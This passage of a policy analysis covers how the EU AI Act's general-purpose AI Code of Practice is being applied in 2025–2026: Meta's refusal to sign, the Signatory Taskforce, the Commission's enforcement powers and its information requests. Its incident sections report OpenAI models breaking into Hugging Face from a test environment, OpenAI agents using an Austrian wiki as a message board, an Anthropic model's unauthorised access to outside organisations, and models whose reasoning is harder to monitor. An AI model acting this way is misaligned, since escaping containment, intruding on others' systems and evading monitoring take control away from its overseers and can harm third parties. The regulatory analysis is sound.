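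The companies known to have received further questions about safety incidents are OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The AI Office may be questioning Meta in private, but there is no public sign that refusing to sign has brought Meta closer scrutiny than the two signatories have faced.

Meta has also given up a place in the Signatory Taskforce, a group chaired by the AI Office that discusses how to apply the code consistently. That could matter for a company worried about legal uncertainty, because the taskforce is one place where signatories can help settle what vague measures mean.

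Meta's refusal to sign the Code has not kept its products out of Europe. *Έτοιμη να αποδεχθεί τις δεσμεύσεις της Meta η Κομισιόν* (Κωστάκη, 2026) reported that the Commission confirmed on 30 November 2026 that Meta had told it about the coming EU release of Muse, Meta's AI agent.

Meta did sign a different EU code in July 2026, the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, which covers the marking and labelling of AI output under Article 50 of the Act. *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026) links the decision to labelling work that the company had been doing since February 2024, and warns against "additional regulatory complexity". Google had given a similar warning when it signed four days earlier, in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026).

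Meta signed the labelling code without reversing its 2025 refusal to sign the general-purpose code, since the two cover different duties. Providers that sign the labelling code must generally put both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark on images, audio and video, and offer a free detection tool. The European Commission (2026) lists Meta as a signatory to the section for providers of AI systems but not the section for companies that use them. As of early December 2026, there were no reports that Meta had changed its position on the general-purpose code.

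### Signatures as evidence of influence

OpenAI and Anthropic both said that the code drew on their safety work. They had a reason to want credit, but the safety chapter's structure supports their claim. Virkkunen also told providers that the code was "aligned with their needs", in a statement quoted by Andrews. She was trying to persuade them to sign, so her statement shows how the Commission wanted developers to see the code but doesn't establish who wrote which part.

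The signatures don't show that these companies shaped the code, because they might also have signed a code they merely found workable. A developer that already tests its models against capability thresholds and publishes system cards has less to change, whether or not it influenced the drafting. Refusing to sign also had drawbacks, at least in principle.

Google's decision is more informative because the company signed after losing on points it had fought over. In private papers, Google had asked for external assessment to be optional in nearly all cases, but the final text kept it as the default. That Google signed anyway suggests the Commission could have held firm on more provisions in the spring without losing the company's signature, though nobody could have been sure of that at the time.

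The developers' complaints are also a poor measure of how strict the code is. Google and xAI singled out the copyright rules for criticism, even though the chairs had dropped the dataset rule. xAI accepted the safety chapter, which contains the longest list of duties but lets each company set its own risk thresholds. Companies may complain most about rules that threaten their access to training data, even when those rules are mild.

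Meta's refusal to sign shows that the code did not meet all of the company's demands, which is some evidence against the idea that the chairs gave developers whatever they asked for. It does not show that the code is strict, because Meta named no provision it found too demanding and had also turned down the much lighter AI Pact.

Meta's refusal does not rule out influence by its competitors. The chairs had adopted a template similar to the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google before Meta published its own framework, and all three companies signed the resulting chapter. Meta may have objected partly to a standard its rivals had helped set, although it has never said so.

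## Applying the code, August 2025 to December 2026

The rules for general-purpose models applied for a year before the Commission could investigate a provider, order it to change anything or impose a fine, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The signatories had that year to work out what phrases such as "appropriate" safeguards required. Much of the code's effect depends on how the AI Office interprets them, so access to the office still mattered after drafting ended.

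### The Signatory Taskforce

The AI Office announced a Signatory Taskforce on 2 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Establishment of the Signatory Taskforce of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The office chairs it, and any signatory may join. Werner (2026) reports in *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* that most have joined. Members exchange views on how to apply the commitments, discuss new research and may comment on guidance documents, separately from any public consultation. The AI Office must convene them at least once a year, and members can ask for more meetings. The fourth meeting took place on 17 July.

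Nobody outside the signatories has a seat on the taskforce. Its rules let it gather insights from third parties but don't give them a right to be heard. Werner compares it to the permanent taskforce under the EU's disinformation code, but the signatories of that code include fact-checkers and civil society groups as well as platforms. The AI taskforce more closely resembles the provider workshops of 2024 and 2025, but has no equivalent of the working groups that ran alongside them.

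There is a reasonable case for this, since the members are discussing how to carry out commitments that only they have made and are no longer writing the text. The AI Office has also promised to register the meetings and publish high-level summaries, subject to commercial confidentiality. This improves on the provider workshops, whose minutes reportedly never reached the other participants. But a company that can explain its difficulties to the regulator several times a year and comment on guidance has a clear advantage over an author or consumer group that reads a short summary afterwards.

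One topic at the taskforce's July meeting was "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a company change its safety approach if a competitor releases a capable but potentially unsafe model. The rationale is that one more dangerous model adds little harm if the public already has access to another. OpenAI added such a clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, the AI Office stressed that companies should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

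This is the best example so far of the office narrowing the freedom the code leaves to developers. It addresses the danger that all the companies relax their standards together, each citing the others as justification. But it is only a remark in a meeting summary. The summary does not define "exceptional", and a company could dispute whether the remark is binding.

The AI Office also explained how data on a model's real-world use could supplement pre-release tests. On copyright, it went through Measure 1.3, which requires companies to let rights-holders find out which web crawlers they use and how those crawlers treat robots.txt. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* adds that providers should publish their other methods of respecting opt-outs. Affected rights-holders, who took no part in the discussion, should also be able to receive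 automatic notice when this information changes.

Outsiders have other ways to reach the AI Office. It has opened a complaint tool for the public, a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on someone else's model. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts that supports the office's enforcement. The Act's Advisory Forum, which brings together business and non-commercial groups, elected a co-chair from each side in November 2026, Uuk reports. The non-commercial co-chair, Laura Lázaro Cabrera, is from the Center for Democracy and Technology, one of the sharper critics of the third draft. These bodies can warn or advise the office, but the taskforce interprets the code with its signatories.

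### The powers that began on 2 August 2026

The Commission, acting through the AI Office, now has four main powers over providers. Cornelißen (2026) sets them out by article in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

| Article | Power | Conditions and limits |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | A false, incomplete or misleading answer can lead to a fine |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it | Available if the documents are insufficient to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk |
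| 93 | Order a provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Usually follows a structured dialogue, in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission makes binding |
| 101 | Impose fines | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The €15 million alternative matters mainly for small developers, because 3% of turnover is far more than €15 million at a company such as Google or OpenAI. A provider can also face a fine for refusing access to a model.

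Enforcement for signatories focuses on whether they adhere to the code, as the European Commission promised in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*.

### The first requests for information

The first formal requests went out on 24 August, according to Mätzler. Another cited date, 29 August, must be the date of a later report, because Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* and Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) had already covered the requests on 26 August.

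Borak counted more than 30 recipients in the US, Europe and Asia. Euractiv gives the same number for the questions on copyright alone. Both can be right if nearly all the recipients got the copyright questions and only some also got questions on safety. Mätzler describes the questions on Article 55 as an addition for providers whose models carry systemic risk, which supports this explanation.

Virkkunen did not name the recipients but told Euractiv that they included some developers of the most advanced models. She said the AI Office had left out some providers because it had been in close dialogue with them for months. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the requests went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the office, according to Cornelißen. A formal request in August therefore did not necessarily mean that the office suspected a company of anything.

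The copyright requests went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. The safety questions covered:

- how companies protect their models and physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor AI systems can steal a model;
- how much access they give external evaluators, and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations;
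- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

The second item concerned external assessment, which the largest developers had spent months trying to make voluntary. Article 55 does not mention external evaluators, but by asking about them in its first round of enforcement, the AI Office treated external assessment as a normal part of compliance. If any recipients had not signed the safety chapter, the office was also using the code as a benchmark for companies that had not agreed to it.

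Mätzler notes that the office titled these letters "Simple request for information". In *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, Stan (2026) writes that refusing an information request is enough for a fine. According to Euractiv, there is an extra step: if a company ignores the first request, the Commission sends a second, and can fine the company if it still does not answer. The letters were therefore a fairly mild first step, although the duty to answer truthfully already applied.

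### Questions about the 2026 safety incidents

In July 2026, shortly before the new powers took effect, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face from a test environment. The EU lawmaker Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that he urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

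The complaint may be unfair to OpenAI, since Euractiv also reported that the company had notified the EU of the hack under the AI Act. It is not clear whether OpenAI did so before publishing the post. The code's five-day deadline covers only the report to the AI Office, and nobody has to tell Parliament, so Benifei could have learned of the incident from a blog even if OpenAI had met every deadline. In that case the problem would be how little the public and Parliament hear about incident reports.

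In September, outsiders again could not tell whether a leading signatory, OpenAI, had met one of the code's few fixed deadlines, this one for reporting incidents. OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report but would not say when. The date matters because Article 55 of the AI Act also requires a report "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known about the incident for weeks.

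Regnier said more about the Commission's powers. On 11 September he said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen thought a recall unlikely, but noted that the Commission had never before publicly raised the possibility in connection with particular incidents.

At a summit in Dublin in October, Virkkunen said that the AI Office had sent requests for information on security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. Recipients included OpenAI and Anthropic, whose voluntary disclosures the office had judged insufficient. The requests concerned the Hugging Face hack and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The two companies' close contact with the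 office may have spared them a formal request in August.

By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

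Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One difficulty is that its duties apply to models that a provider places on the EU market, and the model that attacked Hugging Face was being tested. The code is more useful to the AI Office because its safety chapter also requires signatories to assess and secure models during development. If the office relied on the code, OpenAI and Anthropic would be in a weaker position to object than a company that had not signed, but they could still argue in court that the Act does not cover such incidents.

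The Commission has announced no fine under these rules, but that is not yet a sign of leniency. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares this to enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Under that law, the Commission opened proceedings against X within months and then against several other platforms. None of these early cases produced a fine in the first year, though some platforms began to take compliance more seriously.

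### The energy inquiry

An inquiry by the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, concerns whether the code falls short of the Act. The Act requires providers to keep up-to-date information on their models' energy consumption, including during development. A member of the European Parliament complained that the code seems to exempt providers from this requirement in certain circumstances. The complaint probably stems from the code's documentation form, which lets a provider omit the energy used in training if it cannot estimate the figure because a computing or hardware supplier has not given it essential information.

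A company that rents its computing power may not know how much electricity the data centre used. But the Act allows an estimate based on the computing resources used, which a developer normally knows. The complaint therefore looks well founded, at least for large developers.

The Commission replied to the complaint without addressing its merits, saying that it could only decide whether the code as a whole was adequate and could not amend the text as the complainant wanted. In February 2026 the European Ombudsman, Anjinho, opened an inquiry (*Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*). She asked the Commission to address the concern about energy, to clarify why it could not assess individual elements of the code, and to explain how it would decide whether to give the code general validity in the EU. She wanted a first meeting by 20 March.

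The Commission has a point about the text, because the chairs wrote it and companies signed that version, but this does not prevent the Commission from saying whether one provision is consistent with the Act. The AI Office has told signatories how to treat marginal-risk clauses without amending the code, and it could likewise say that the exemption does not release a provider from its legal duty. Until it does, a company can follow the form, expect the Commission to judge it by its adherence to the code, and still fail to comply with the Act.

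The inquiry was still open in spring 2026. In July the amendments to the Act removed the power to give the code general validity, so Anjinho's question about that power no longer mattered much. She can find maladministration and recommend a remedy, but she cannot order the Commission to adopt it.

### Two readings of the code

Developers have published their own interpretations of the code. On 31 July, two days before enforcement began, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported that OpenAI had outlined how its safety, security and transparency work matched the code. The company started from its existing practices, mostly those it had cited when it signed, along with its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave.

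The European Commission's October 2026 study of Commitment 8 works in the opposite direction, starting from the code's wording on responsibility for systemic risk. It interprets that wording much as a court would interpret a statute, based on its ordinary meaning, surrounding text and purpose. It also applies the general EU law principles of proportionality, which favours lighter duties where they are sufficient, and *effet utile*, which weighs against readings that would leave a commitment without practical effect.

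A company that starts from its existing committees can nearly always name someone responsible for overseeing risk. The study's checklist instead starts from four separate roles and the people, money, information and computing power that each should have. A company with one safety team doing everything might look compliant when it starts from its committees but incomplete when measured against the checklist.

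OpenAI's account shows how the company understands its commitments, but OpenAI had no incentive to point out gaps. The study is more independent of the companies, and it shows that the code contains enough legal basis for a stricter reading. Neither binds the AI Office, whose view matters more because it enforces the rules, and the EU courts would have the final say.

### Whose criteria the AI Office enforces

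The code lets companies set their own risk tiers, and some critics think this undermines enforcement. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the AI Office has little power over the definitions it enforces, and that these are hard to compare between companies. She is particularly concerned about value judgements that look like technical ones. For instance, GPT-6 Astra sometimes refused dangerous tasks when OpenAI tested its capabilities, and OpenAI counted the refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the tasks. Martino Lena considers this defensible, but OpenAI did not distinguish it from a technical choice in the system card.

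In another of her examples, OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor and released it anyway, relying mainly on the model's underlying alignment. Better science cannot fully settle whether that was acceptable. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three AI policy organisations, made a related complaint in an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises. They wrote that the most demanding duties depend on providers' self-declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

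The AI Office can, however, check a company's safety claims itself. Under Article 91 it can demand the documents behind a claim, and under Article 92 it can test the model. It has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser to support this testing. By 10 September, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to Astra and Anthropic's Mythos 5 and was testing them. The Commission also asked about monitoring in November, so it had noticed at least one of the choices that Martino Lena thinks it is likely to miss.

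This reply works for factual claims. If a company reports that its model solves 30% of a set of hacking challenges and the office finds that it solves 60%, the company's safety argument fails by its own standard. The reply works much less well for the standard itself, because no test can show that a company has set a risk tier too high.

The AI Office could still challenge a lenient tier under Article 55, even if the company's own framework allows it. But the office has promised to judge signatories mainly by their adherence to the code, and has published no minimum tiers to hold them to. The critics are therefore right about the level of danger a company may accept, though they understate how much the office can find out. The office could use guidance to set limits on tiers similar to those in its statement on marginal-risk clauses.

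Martino Lena proposes a more modest change for the next revision of the code. The AI Office would keep a public list of the points at which developers make value judgements, and each company would have to explain its decision on each one. The office could then compare companies and challenge the outliers without setting the standard in advance. Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside the leading developers.

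The AI Office has to review the code at least every two years, so the first review is due by the summer of 2027. According to the European Commission, signatories would then have to decide whether to sign the updated version. Companies could again threaten not to sign, but this time the Commission could investigate and fine a company that did not sign.
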